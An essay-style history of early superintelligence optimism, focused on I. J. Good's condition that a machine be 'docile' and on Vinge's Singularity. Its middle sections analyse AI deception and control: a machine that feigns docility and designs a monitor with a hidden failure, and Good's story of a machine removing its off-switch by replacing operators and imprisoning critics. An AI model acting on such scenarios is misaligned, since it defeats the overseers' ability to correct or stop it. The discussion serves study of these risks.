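# Superintelligence Optimism Before Friendly AI, 1959–2002

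## Early hopes for machines smarter than people

A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly every kind of thinking. Between 1959 and 2002 a small number of writers, mostly mathematicians, engineers and programmers, argued that people would soon build one. Many hoped for benefits such as an end to disease and drudgery and a better chance that humanity would survive. They disagreed about why the outcome would be good. Some thought it depended on the machine's obedience. Others expected people to merge with the machines, or were content to be succeeded by them, and a few believed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out for itself what was right. Around 2000 some of the same people came to think that a good outcome required someone to design the machine's goals very carefully in advance.

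I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that would far surpass even the cleverest person in every kind of intellectual work. The later term "superintelligence" is broader. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to spread it, applies it to any intellect that does far better than today's best human minds "across many very general cognitive domains". Wilks (2019) quotes this definition in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* to criticise Bostrom's use of it. An enhanced human or a network of people and computers could meet the definition, but a chess program could not, however well it played, because chess is a single narrow domain.

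### The writers and where they met

Good was a British statistician who had worked as a codebreaker with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In June 1959 he ended an IBM research report on perceptrons, an early kind of artificial neural network, with a page on machines that would design better machines (Good 1959). Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, gave the expected arrival of machines smarter than people its popular name, the Singularity, in 1983. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, published *Mind Children* in 1988. In the late 1990s Eliezer Yudkowsky, born in 1979 and self-taught, wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, but a few years later he was the chief advocate of designing its goals first.

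That younger generation met on the mailing list of the Extropians, transhumanists who hoped to use technology to overcome human biological limits. Max More, who had studied at Oxford and gone to Los Angeles for a doctorate on personal identity, developed the movement's ideas there with Tom Morrow, and described them to The Observer (1995) as a "rational transhumanism". The list began in 1991, according to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe. Its first years are hard to reconstruct because early subscribers had agreed to keep their discussions private and the public archive starts only in 1996. A comment published by Roots of Progress, evidently written by More, names Bostrom and Yudkowsky among the participants. It also dismisses the precautionary principle as "disastrous", which suggests that people on the list who wanted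 to slow a technology down were expected to justify it.

Members also used the list to get practical advice. In *History of ExI and Foresight?*, Yudkowsky (1999) asked how the Extropy Institute and the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group, had found their first funders and volunteers, and added that members could surely guess why. By July 2001, Yudkowsky was signing messages as a research fellow of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

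### The intelligence explosion

Most of these hopes rest on one mechanism, which Good called the intelligence explosion. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that does all intellectual work better than people do. Since designing machines is intellectual work, such a machine would design better machines than people can, and its successor would be better still at designing the next. Whether progress continues depends on how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. If each one leads, on average, to another half its size, the total (1 + ½ + ¼ + ...) never passes 2, and progress dies down. If each leads to slightly more than one other of the same size, the total keeps growing until it reaches some physical limit. Good thought that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow from the first ultraintelligent machine, but his definition doesn't guarantee this, because the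 difficulty of each round of design might grow faster than the designer's ability.

### Three meanings of "Singularity"

Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 column in *Omni* as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes the column in its entry for *Singularity*. Once people create intelligences greater than their own, Vinge wrote, history will reach a point as hard to see into as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". The known laws of physics give no usable answer at the center of a black hole. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) pointed out that John von Neumann had used the word in conversation in the 1950s. Von Neumann seems to have meant the quickening pace of ordinary progress, but Vinge insisted that superhuman intelligence was the essence of the Singularity.

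Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: What is the singularity?*, told the Extropians how the word's meaning had drifted. After Vinge, people tried to calculate the date, usually by extending Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power, to the capacity of a human brain. Others asked what would happen if computers whose speed doubles every two years took over the research that doubles it. After the first two-year doubling, the second would take one year, the third six months, and the fourth three months, so infinitely many doublings would be complete in four years. The name then spread to any graph that ran to infinity, including a curve fitted to world population that reached infinity in 2029 and had nothing to do with intelligence.

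Yudkowsky sorted the remaining uses of "singularity" into three schools in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Each school has a modest core claim and a much stronger one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than the past did | Progress follows smooth curves, and the arrival of AI can be dated from them | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart |
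| Event horizon | Minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind | Nobody less intelligent than such a mind can predict anything about that future | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make still smarter minds | The feedback is fast and ends in superintelligence | Good, Yudkowsky |

According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute post, the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. Someone who makes predictions about 2099 by extending a curve of computing power assumes that the curve will still hold after machines more intelligent than people take over the research. On the event-horizon view, nobody can know whether it will. On the explosion view, it won't, because progress would then run at the speed of transistors.

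The choice among the three also affects how much hope is justified. If the strong event-horizon claim is true, optimism about what follows the Singularity has no more support than pessimism. The claim is probably too strong. Yudkowsky illustrates it with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997: to know where it will move, one must play as well as it does. But a weak player who can't predict any of its moves can still predict losing to it. Similarly, if a superintelligence has goals, people may be able to predict something about the outcome without knowing the steps that lead to it, and most later arguments about its goals depend on this. On the explosion view, if the change took days or months, people would have little time to correct a mistake in the first machine, so a great deal would depend on its initial state.

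### Will it come, can it be controlled, is it good?

Writers on superintelligence often answered three separate questions in one breath. Will it come? Can people control it? Would its coming be good?

The early writers looked at computers and brains to estimate when machines would become smarter than people. Good guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which puts it between about 1972 and 1989. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he named 1978. Vinge, relying mainly on trends in hardware, said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. These estimates don't bear on whether people could control such a machine, which depends on its goals and on whether the people in charge can follow what it is doing quickly enough to step in. Judging whether the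 outcome would be good requires a view about what is worth having, and for whom. Control doesn't settle this, because a perfectly obedient machine could serve a tyrant, and one that obeyed nobody could turn out to be kind. A person who regards intelligent machines as humanity's children, as Moravec did, may call the outcome good even if people no longer run the world.

A chip engineer in 1995 who had plotted the price of computing for twenty years could be certain that machines would outthink people by 2030 and still not know whether to look forward to it. She might hope they would help her brother, whose illness no doctor could treat, but expect them to eliminate the profession her daughter was training for. The price of chips was good evidence of when such machines would arrive, but it couldn't show her what they would do.

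Vinge came close to holding this position in earnest. In remarks collected by Elon University, he called his own vision "very narrow". He expected machines as intelligent as people to lead soon to machines more intelligent than any person, which would end the human era, and he thought nothing beyond that point could be known. Good's 1962 essay shows how easily separate questions get combined. Within a few lines it goes from an explosion in science to medicine making "giant strides every month" to machines that give political advice, and it deals with the problem of control almost entirely by requiring that the machines be "properly 'motivated'". Good defended the idea that a machine could have motives but left open how to give it the proper ones.

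Such a proviso separates conditional from unconditional optimists. Conditional optimists expect a good outcome only if some stated requirement is met, while unconditional optimists expect one whatever anyone does, for instance because they think great intelligence brings good values with it. Unconditional optimists therefore have no reason to wait, since delay only postpones the benefits, but conditional optimists have work to do first. How hopeful conditional optimists are also depends on how likely they think the requirement is to be met. Someone who thinks an obedient machine would be a blessing but that nobody will manage to build one is, for most purposes, a pessimist.

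Between 1959 and 1965, Good set out three very different requirements for machines smarter than people. In 1959 he wrote that the important thing for their builders would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". In 1962 he added a requirement for society: there should sooner or later be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, since several might come into conflict. By 1965 he required the machine itself to be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. A laboratory could meet the first requirement and still see the second fail because a rival government had its own machine.

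### Warnings the optimists could have read

Turing saw the danger before any of these writers. In a 1951 talk he said that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, so that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". lukeprog places this passage eight years before Good's first version of an intelligence explosion. Norbert Wiener (1960), a mathematician and the founder of cybernetics, warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that when a machine acts too fast for people to interrupt, they "had better be quite sure" that the purpose they have put into it is the one they really desire. He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

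The optimists acknowledged such dangers themselves. In 1959, Good mentioned "Utopia" and "the extermination of the human race" in the same sentence. Vinge counted physical extinction among the possibilities. In a passage from *Mind Children* quoted by lukeprog, Moravec conceded that intelligent machines threaten human existence. He argued for building them anyway, reasoning that a culture that stops growing will eventually meet a virus or an asteroid it cannot survive. The optimists had considered the danger, and their hope has to be judged by the reasons they gave for it.

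### Chronology, 1959–2002

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1959 | Good describes an "explosion" of machines designing better machines |
| 1960 | Wiener warns about machines that pursue badly stated purposes |
| 1962 | Good proposes a single machine under the United Nations |
| 1965 | Good defines the ultraintelligent machine and adds the condition that it be docile |
| 1970 | Good calls for an association to study the implications, and hopes for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980, as lukeprog records |
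| 1983 | Vinge first uses "singularity" in print for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence |
| 1988 | Moravec publishes *Mind Children* |
| 1991 | The Extropian mailing list begins |
| 1993 | Vinge presents *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a symposium sponsored by NASA |
| 1999 | Yudkowsky asks the Extropians how such institutes get started |
| 2000 | Yudkowsky defines a "Singularitarian" as someone who thinks greater-than-human intelligence desirable and works towards it |
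| 2001 | Yudkowsky publishes *Creating Friendly AI* |
| 2002 | By now Yudkowsky and his allies treat the design of a machine's goals as the condition of any good outcome |

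## I. J. Good's condition that the machine be docile

Good's condition takes up half a sentence in a paper of more than fifty pages. Most of the paper is about the brain: how people recall things, how groups of nerve cells might hold the meaning of a word, and how a large artificial neural network could learn much as a child does. In Banks (1996), *A Conversation with I. J. Good*, Good said he was provoked to write the paper by the Perceptron, an early neural network by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, which Good had evaluated for IBM, and by a 1949 book by the psychologist Donald Hebb. He gave the material as talks in October 1962 and January 1963 and made his last changes in May 1964.

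### The argument of 1965

Good derived the intelligence explosion from his definition of an ultraintelligent machine and the premise that designing machines is intellectual work. He concluded from this that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The philosopher Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, presents this passage as the basic argument for an intelligence explosion. The argument depends on the definition of an ultraintelligent machine, which covers every intellectual activity, including the design of machines. It therefore applies only to machines that meet a very demanding standard. A machine that outdid every mathematician, doctor and translator but was worse than people at designing computers would not count as ultraintelligent, and the argument gives no reason to expect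 an explosion from it.

Good considered what might stop an intelligence explosion. In a note to his 1962 essay, he wondered whether a brain with more than a certain number of neurons would be impossible to organise and might become "mentally unbalanced", much as a company or a country can grow too large. He preferred simpler explanations for the limits of human brains, such as that a much larger head would make people top-heavy. He thought it more likely than not that machine intelligence had no ceiling. If it had one, he expected rapid progress to depend on specially bred men and women, who might then find a way past it.

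Good took another obstacle from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He answered that the machine could improve itself instead, by acquiring new equipment, until nobody would recognise it. The explosion would continue, but control would be harder. People who had learned to manage the original machine would be dealing with a different one, and the self-interest that made it refuse to design a rival might make it refuse other requests too.

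The claim that the machine would be the "last invention" depends on the word "need". People could still invent things for pleasure, but they could leave all the necessary inventing to the machine, provided they could use what it invented. If the machine isn't docile, people need at least one more invention, a way to control it, and they have to produce it without the machine's help. Docility is therefore a premise of the argument, and without it the claim about the last invention is false.

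### Survival, cost and value

Good opened the paper with a much bolder claim: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He didn't explain there what threatened humanity, though a few pages later he mentioned problems that "microbes and men" had created. The documentary filmmaker Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, thinks Good had in mind the nuclear arms race, pollution and war. Barrat also suspects Good's work at Bletchley Park, where early computers helped defeat Germany, made it easier for him to believe that a machine could save the world. In his own account to Banks, Good mentioned only neural networks.

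The opening claim makes the machine necessary for survival but not sufficient, since a machine that wasn't docile might itself bring humanity to an end. Building the machine "early" also conflicts with the condition, because the original danger remains while people make sure the machine is docile. Suppose the danger is a war with a 1 percent chance of breaking out each year, and a machine built today would have a 60 percent chance of being docile. If people wait ten years, there is about a 90 percent chance that they will still be around to build it, so waiting is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of docility above about 66 percent. Good gave no figures for either risk, so his paper can't show that an early machine would be safer than a late one.

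The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden argued on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine with ordinary abilities would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the cost.

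Good doesn't derive this figure in the 1965 paper, but his 1962 essay contains something like a reason for it. He thought the main problem was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Reaching the level of a human baby would cost many times more, but getting from there to "the baby Newton and better" would add only a small percentage, presumably because Newton's brain was made of much the same material as anyone else's. This is reasonable for a machine as intelligent as Newton, but an ultraintelligent machine has to be far better than Newton at everything, and nobody had an example of such a mind from which to estimate the cost. Extra neurons alone may not be enough. Good reported an estimate that a whale's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human one, and joked that some whales might be ultraintelligent.

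The estimate also matters for control. If ultraintelligence costs only twice as much as human-level intelligence, a government that can afford the lesser machine can soon afford the greater one. People would have little time to practise on machines they could still understand.

Good estimated the machine's worth in a unit he called the keynes, based on another writer's estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes was worth at least 100 billion pounds to the world. Good thought a megakeynes, a million times that amount, might not be extravagant for a machine that gave humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He doubted that anyone would provide more than a thousandth of a keynes, or 100 million pounds, to build it. On these figures, a project with that budget would be worth funding even if its chance of success were one in a billion.

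But Good added that "the sign is uncertain", because the human race might instead become redundant. This changes the calculation completely. Let *q* be the chance that the machine is docile, *V* its value if it is, and *L* the loss if it isn't. Leaving aside the cost of building it, the expected value is

*qV* − (1 − *q*)*L*,

which is positive only if *q* is greater than *L*/(*V* + *L*). If the possible loss is as large as the possible gain, the machine must be more likely than not to be docile. If the loss is nine times as large, the chance of docility must be above 90 percent. Making the prize a thousand times bigger makes no difference if the loss grows with it. So the case for building the machine rests on how likely it is to meet the condition, which Good never estimated.

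### What the condition asks for

Good required only that the machine be docile enough to explain how people could control it, not that people actually control it. A machine could meet this condition while remaining free to act as it liked, and people would still have to use its explanation to bring it under control.

"Docile" originally meant easy to teach, which suits Good's proposal that people educate the machine through reward and punishment. His condition, however, requires the machine to teach people. He expected it to need ordinary language, at first so that its instructor could teach it quickly, and later so that it could quickly teach the instructor. The machine must therefore solve the hardest part of the problem, which is finding a way to control a mind far better than any human one. According to Barrat, Good did not believe that people would even know how to control such a machine.

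People can only "keep" a machine under control if they already control it, so Good seems to have assumed a period in which the machine would at least answer questions and wait. Telling someone how to do something also usually means giving instructions that work. A stranger who sends a traveller the wrong way hasn't told her how to reach the station, even if he meant to help. If Good meant "tell us how" in this strict sense, the machine needs knowledge as well as goodwill. But "docile" describes only its disposition, which doesn't ensure that its instructions are correct.

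The builders might also have trouble judging the machine's advice on how to control it. In an earlier paper, which he summarised in 1962, Good had suggested that people would tend to say a machine had made a judgement when its designers didn't fully understand the logic of its decision. He expected such judgements from machines that learn by reinforcement, which is how he meant to educate the ultraintelligent machine. Its advice would probably be a judgement of this kind.

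### A truthful machine, a mistaken one and a pretender

Suppose a laboratory has built an ultraintelligent machine and asks the machine how to keep it under control. It replies with a design for a monitor that will halt it whenever it starts to do something its operators have forbidden. The engineers can understand most of the design, but not all of it.

If the machine is willing and truthful and its design is sound, the engineers install the monitor and it works, as Good hoped. But the engineers have to understand the instructions well enough to carry them out, and the machine has to wait while they do. Good's condition also mentions only the first ultraintelligent machine, while the explosion consists of its successors, and he admitted that he could not guess what principles they would work on. A monitor that can read the first machine's plans may be useless on the tenth, so the engineers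 would have to ask again each time. If each generation had an independent 99 percent chance of giving good advice, the chance that fifty in a row would do so is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent. The odds would be better if each machine could help check the next, and worse if a small error in one design passed into all the later ones.

A machine that wants the engineers to control it might also be mistaken in believing that the monitor will work, because the monitor could have a flaw that neither it nor they have noticed. By definition, an ultraintelligent machine would be far better than any human researcher at finding such flaws, but being better than people at a problem doesn't guarantee solving it. An editor's note to Good's 1962 essay made this point, warning that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a long time to make much progress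 on them.

Self-knowledge may be a particularly hard case. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) recalled that one of the best breast-stroke swimmers at his old school couldn't describe what he did, although he was exceptionally intelligent. Good used the story to distinguish understanding from merely behaving correctly. A machine that had learned to be docile through thousands of small reinforcements might be like the swimmer. It would do as people asked, but if they asked why, or what might make it stop, it could give a sincere but false answer.

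The last machine only appears willing. It has aims of its own and sees that people will give it more freedom if they trust it. It therefore supplies a monitor that works in every test the engineers can think of but fails in one situation that only the machine has foreseen. When the engineers receive the design, they cannot tell this machine from the truthful one, because both have answered promptly and in detail and offered to explain anything unclear.

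### Is the condition circular?

A machine that only pretends to be docile shows the problem with relying on a machine's advice about how to control it. People want the advice because they don't yet control the machine. But they can safely follow it only if they already have good reason to trust the machine, and assurances from a machine they don't control are a poor reason.

Good's own statistics give an exact way to state the objection. He measured the support that an observation *E* gives to one hypothesis over another by its "weight of evidence", the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. Here the ratio is

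P(*E* | the machine is docile) / P(*E* | the machine is pretending),

where *E* is the observation that the machine gives helpful-looking advice about control. A docile machine would give such advice, and so would a competent pretender. If both are certain to give it, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the advice is no evidence of docility at all. Engineers who thought a docile machine nine times as likely as a pretender before they asked should think exactly the same afterwards. They have learned only that the machine isn't openly disobedient.

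Good's condition is not strictly circular. Engineers could know that a machine is docile today without knowing how to keep it docile, so its advice could tell them something new. But before using that advice, they would need a reason to trust it that doesn't come from the advice itself.

The best reply is that engineers can start by questioning a machine about as clever as they are, or a little less so, instead of an ultraintelligent one, and check its suggestions as they would check a colleague's. With its help they develop better controls, which they use on a slightly more capable machine, and so on. A machine of modest ability that only pretended to be docile would also make mistakes. Suppose a test exposes half of all pretenders and a docile machine always passes. Each pass then doubles the odds in favour of docility, and ten independent passes multiply them by 1,024, turning odds of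 nine to one into more than nine thousand to one. Real tests would not be independent, since a pretender that had found a way to pass one would probably pass others like it, but they would still provide some evidence.

It also helps that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. In 1962 Good gave the example of a computer that had to prove that if the sides *OA* and *OB* of a triangle are equal, then the angles at *A* and *B* are equal too. Its proof compared the triangle with its own mirror image. Since *OA* = *OB*, *OB* = *OA*, and the angle between them is the same, triangles *AOB* and *BOA* are congruent, so the angles at *A* and *B* are equal. Good thought some of these machine proofs were better than the ones the programmers would have found, yet anyone who has studied geometry can check this one in a minute. Advice about control would be as safe to accept if it came in this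 form. Some of it could, such as a proof that a program never sends a certain command. But whether a machine's aims will stay the same after it redesigns itself depends on what a complicated physical system will do in circumstances nobody has yet seen, and a proof settles that only if its assumptions about the system are true.

The reply works best if there is a long period of modestly intelligent machines, which Good's own views make unlikely. If ultraintelligence costs only twice as much as human-level intelligence, engineers may have no time to improve the machines gradually. In his 1959 lecture, Good had predicted that no artificial brain would be very useful until it was near a critical size, after which there would be "only a very short transition period" before a great many exceedingly good ones appeared. He therefore argued that work on imitating intelligence with ordinary computers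 was especially important, because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

Some AI laboratories have since planned to use AI systems in alignment research, the attempt to make such systems do what people intend. In 2023 OpenAI announced that it would try to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability and use it to help align more capable systems. Like Good's condition, this plan relies on machines for advice about controlling machines. But it starts with a system whose work people might still be able to check, so it depends on the reply just described, including the assumption that the modest stage lasts long enough to be useful.

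### How the clause gets lost

Many people know Good's sentence only in a shortened form. The organism.earth collection *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* ends it at "need ever make", which removes the condition that the machine be docile and turns a conditional claim into a promise. Barrat thinks people very often leave out this condition, as well as the opening sentence about survival. Nobody seems to have counted, and some sources do print the sentence with its ending, including Special Collections at Virginia Tech, which holds Good's papers.

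Good is partly to blame when readers take him for an unconditional optimist. In the conclusions of the same paper, he wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would probably be built within the twentieth century and would be the last invention people need make, "since it will lead to an 'intelligence explosion'". He gave no condition there, not even that the machine be docile, although he did warn that the change to society would be unimaginable.

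### An aim in 1959, a United Nations oracle in 1962

In an earlier lecture, given at IBM in December 1958 and published the following June, Good imagined a $100 million machine that could design a better one. Machines would then take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer have to work. Because the outcome would depend on how the machines handled this, Good put the requirement on their builders, asking them to give the machines the aim of serving people.

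A machine that aimed to serve people would do more than a docile one, because it would look for dangers nobody had asked about. It would also be less obedient, because it might refuse an order it thought would harm them. A docile machine would help whoever gave the orders. The 1959 requirement avoids the circularity, because the builders must supply the aim before the machine becomes powerful. But they would have to do the hard part, stating the aim correctly, which Wiener warned about the next year with his bottle factory.

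The lecture hints at how an aim might fit into such a machine. Good defined learning for an organisation that has an aim and a procedure for pursuing it. The organisation learns if it uses experience to change the procedure in a way that tends to improve it. It can also learn at a higher level, by improving how it changes its procedures. The aim stays the same throughout and is the standard for judging whether a change is an improvement. This would suit a machine that repeatedly redesigned itself while still serving people. But the definition assumes a fixed aim and gives no reason why a real machine would keep one.

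Elsewhere in the same lecture, Good proposed that an automaton should be able to reward itself whenever it found a better way to classify its experiences, much as a child enjoys simply understanding things. He assumed that the designers would set how much weight the machine gave to understanding. Such a machine would have at least two aims, to understand and to serve, and he didn't discuss what it should do when they conflicted. For example, a machine that gave great weight to understanding the human brain might use people in ways they would object to.

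By 1962 Good was thinking about machines that give political and economic advice. They would need to do this to make up for the problems they caused. Medicine would eliminate disease and produce overpopulation, and cheap robots would produce unemployment. The advisers had to be "properly 'motivated'", and Good answered the objection that machines can't have motives by pointing out that a homing missile already behaves as if it had one. The example shows that a machine can pursue a target without feeling anything, but the missile's designers could specify its target exactly, and nobody had specified the public good in this way.

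People also had to accept the advice. Good wrote that the suggestions must be sensible and that the machines should come in "impressive status-acquiring boxes". He was joking, at least in part, but an impressive box would make people trust bad advice as much as good. He also described robots that would take orders from people, but their "brains" would probably be inside the main machines, which would be in constant communication with the robots' bodies. A householder who told a robot to stop would depend on the main machine to pass on the order.

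Good's route to a single oracle under the United Nations is odd. If America and Russia built the first two machines, he wrote, the machines would meet at a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and would "presumably decide to connect themselves together into a single machine". He thought this might lead to world government. But in 1962 neither government would have ordered its machine to merge with the enemy's. If the machines merged anyway, they would no longer be under their builders' control, and it is hard to see why they would then be docile enough to obey the United Nations.

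### Why the power switch may not help

Five years after stating the docility condition, Good returned to the subject in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970). He sorted computers into thirteen generations, the last five still to come, and still expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades. He also mentioned a proposal for "press-button peace" through international cooperation by computer. But he now emphasized the dangers as much as the promise, and he wanted someone to start an association to deal with them. The passages lukeprog reproduces from the paper include Good's best argument about control.

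Some people had suggested keeping a hand on the power switch, and Good replied with a story. The machine recommends who should operate it and suggests paying them well. It chooses older men, who won't worry about losing their jobs. Later it replaces them with robots, so that nobody is left who might switch it off. It has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks", and if ridicule isn't enough, it has them imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people must watch the "motivation" of the machines, "if possible", as they should with politicians.

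Good's 1965 condition relied on the machine's advice to provide the safeguard. The story is a problem for that condition because, by 1970, Good had described how such advice could remove a safeguard. The machine begins its takeover with sensible suggestions about staffing and pay. A manager would have no reason to object to any one of them and would probably think the machine docile.

Good's comparison with politicians is less reassuring than he may have intended. Voters can judge a politician's motives because journalists and rival politicians are about as clever as the politician and have reasons to expose a lie. No human would be as clever as an ultraintelligent machine. Other machines might expose its lies, but people would then have to judge those machines' motives too.

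### A world with nobody in it

lukeprog also quotes Good on what would be lost if the machines took over and humanity died out. A society of machines might carry on in complicated and interesting ways, Good wrote, but if machines can't be conscious, it would all be pointless, because there would be "no one there to be interested". He gave this "zombie world" a utility of zero. Many human societies, in which most people lived in misery while a few lived in luxury, had in his view a utility below zero, so an empty world would be preferable to them.

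When Good valued the zombie world at zero, he was judging the outcome, and that judgement doesn't depend on whether anyone could control the machines. He compared that world with miserable societies, not with the future that a docile machine was supposed to bring. If that future would be worth a great deal, a world worth zero would be a great loss. The value of zero also assumes that the machines have no experiences, and Good was unsure of that. In 1962 he had allowed that machines might feel pleasure and pain, and in 1965 he listed among the ethical problems whether it would be right to dismantle an ultraintelligent machine once it became obsolete. A world of conscious machines could be far better or far worse than zero, depending on how they lived.

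### Asking the machine about ethics

In 1982 Good extended his idea of asking the machine how to control it to include asking it about morality. lukeprog quotes him as saying that after 2,500 years of work, philosophers' problems were "nowhere near solution". If people had to solve these problems before they could design an ethical machine, they might wait forever. Good did not rule out building the ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it to solve them.

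The proposal is attractive because the machine would by definition be better at philosophy than any philosopher, and its builders would not have to commit in advance to a moral theory that might be wrong. But they would have to build the machine before it could answer, and until then it would need some other reason to behave well. The only candidates in Good's work are the aim of 1959 and the docility of 1965.

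Checking the answer would also be harder than checking advice about control. If the machine's monitor fails to halt it in a test, the engineers can see that something is wrong. They have no comparable test if the machine says that people have much weaker duties to their children than they think, or much stronger duties to insects. People could reject every answer that conflicts with their existing beliefs, but then they would learn nothing from asking. If they accept such answers because the machine is so intelligent, they give up their only check on a pretender. Yudkowsky's 2001 design, in which the machine helps to correct its own goals, was partly meant to address this difficulty.

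### "Extinction" in place of "survival"

In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good, then in his eighties, its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. He wrote one in the third person, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. Barrat learned of it years later from Leslie Pendleton, Good's former assistant. In it Good recalled the opening sentence of the 1965 paper and said that he had written it during the Cold War and now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition meant that people could not prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared humanity to lemmings.

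Barrat, who had always counted Good among the optimists, calls this a late U-turn, but it was less sudden than that. Good had mentioned extermination in 1959 and worried about redundancy in 1965, and his machine of 1970 executed its critics. By 1998 he thought the bad outcome more likely and had a different reason for expecting it. In 1962 he had supposed that the American and Russian machines would settle their countries' rivalry by joining together, but in 1998 he gave rivalry between countries as the reason nobody would be able to stop. A government that fears a rival's machine has little time to find out whether its own is docile, and even if one laboratory built a docile machine, another might not.

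## Vernor Vinge's Singularity: unavoidable, but not promised to be good

By 1998 Good had come to think that rivalry between countries would keep anyone from stopping the machines. Competition was already central to the essay Vinge presented in 1993, subtitled *How to Survive in the Post-Human Era*. Vinge argued that people could not prevent the Singularity if it was technically possible, and could not expect to control it afterwards. He admitted to "rampant technological optimism", but didn't promise that anyone would survive.

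### A problem for science fiction

Vinge came up with the term on a scientific panel in 1982, according to an interview quoted by the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction. He thought that once a machine was as intelligent as a person, people would soon no longer be the source of new ideas, and what followed would be "in some sense unknowable". He presented this idea in a 900-word *Omni* column in January 1983, where he complained that the Singularity was already troubling science fiction writers. To keep the world intelligible, he wrote, anyone who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between. Ten years later he reported that even stories about empires within the solar system had become hard to write.

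The writers' trouble is weak evidence about the future, because a novelist needs characters whom readers can follow through a whole book and a forecaster needs much less. But the 1993 essay also made an argument about speed. Vinge wrote that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can imagine what would happen if they tried something. He argued that machines able to run such simulations even faster would bring an equally large change, and that developments people had expected in a million years might come in the next century.

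Vinge saw four ways to reach superhuman intelligence: computers might "wake up", large networks might do so together with their users, people might become intimately linked to computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. He took the number of routes as a further reason for confidence. Four independent routes, each with a 50 percent chance of success, would give about a 94 percent chance that at least one succeeds. Vinge's routes are not independent, because the first three rely on better computer hardware, and he later noted that the biological one does too, indirectly.

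### "If it can happen, it will"

Vinge considered that the Singularity might never come. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had argued against thinking machines, and nobody knew how much computing a brain does. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons do far more than people generally believed, so the gap might be as large as a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, closing the first gap would take 20 years, until 2012, and closing the second would take about 66, until 2058. Vinge thought that if the gap was the larger one, progress might stop because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly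 complex work of designing chips.

In *Technological Singularity*, a reprint of his essay with notes he added in 2003, Vinge (2013) wrote that he had left out the strongest argument against the Singularity. People might build hardware as powerful as a brain and still not know how to organise it. He summed this up in a half-serious law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each doubling of the hardware would add the same small amount, so if a computer a million times as powerful as some starting model had a software score of 20, one a billion times as powerful would score only 30.

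In 2003 Vinge still considered 2005 to 2030 a reasonable range for the arrival of superhuman intelligence. As of December 2026, four years of that range remain. AI systems already prove famous open conjectures and do a growing share of the leading laboratories' research, though none clearly surpasses people at nearly every kind of thinking. Arrival by 2030 no longer looks far-fetched, and Vinge's range has held up much better than Good's guess of 1978.

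Vinge thought nothing would stop the Singularity if the obstacles could be overcome. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids one only ensures that someone else gets it first. He thought this would hold even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". A ban works only if every group able to build the machine obeys it. If twenty groups are able to and each has a 95 percent chance of refraining, the chance that all of them refrain is only about 36 percent.

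Vinge's claim that governments would race to build the machine fits badly with his view that nobody could control it. A government gains nothing by being first if it expects the machine to destroy it along with its enemies. Governments that shared Vinge's fears would have much less reason to race than he supposed, and some reason to inspect one another's laboratories. His argument is stronger when applied to small steps. Each slightly better program for designing aircraft is useful and seems harmless, so a government never sees which step to forbid. Vinge expected the decisive step to surprise even the people who took it, and he imagined a researcher protesting that they had only been "tweaking some parameters".

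Vinge later softened the claim. Replying to critics in 1998, he called superhuman intelligence "a plausible eventuality" if progress continued for some years, and described the Singularity as one of the more likely of several scenarios.

### Rabbits and their tools

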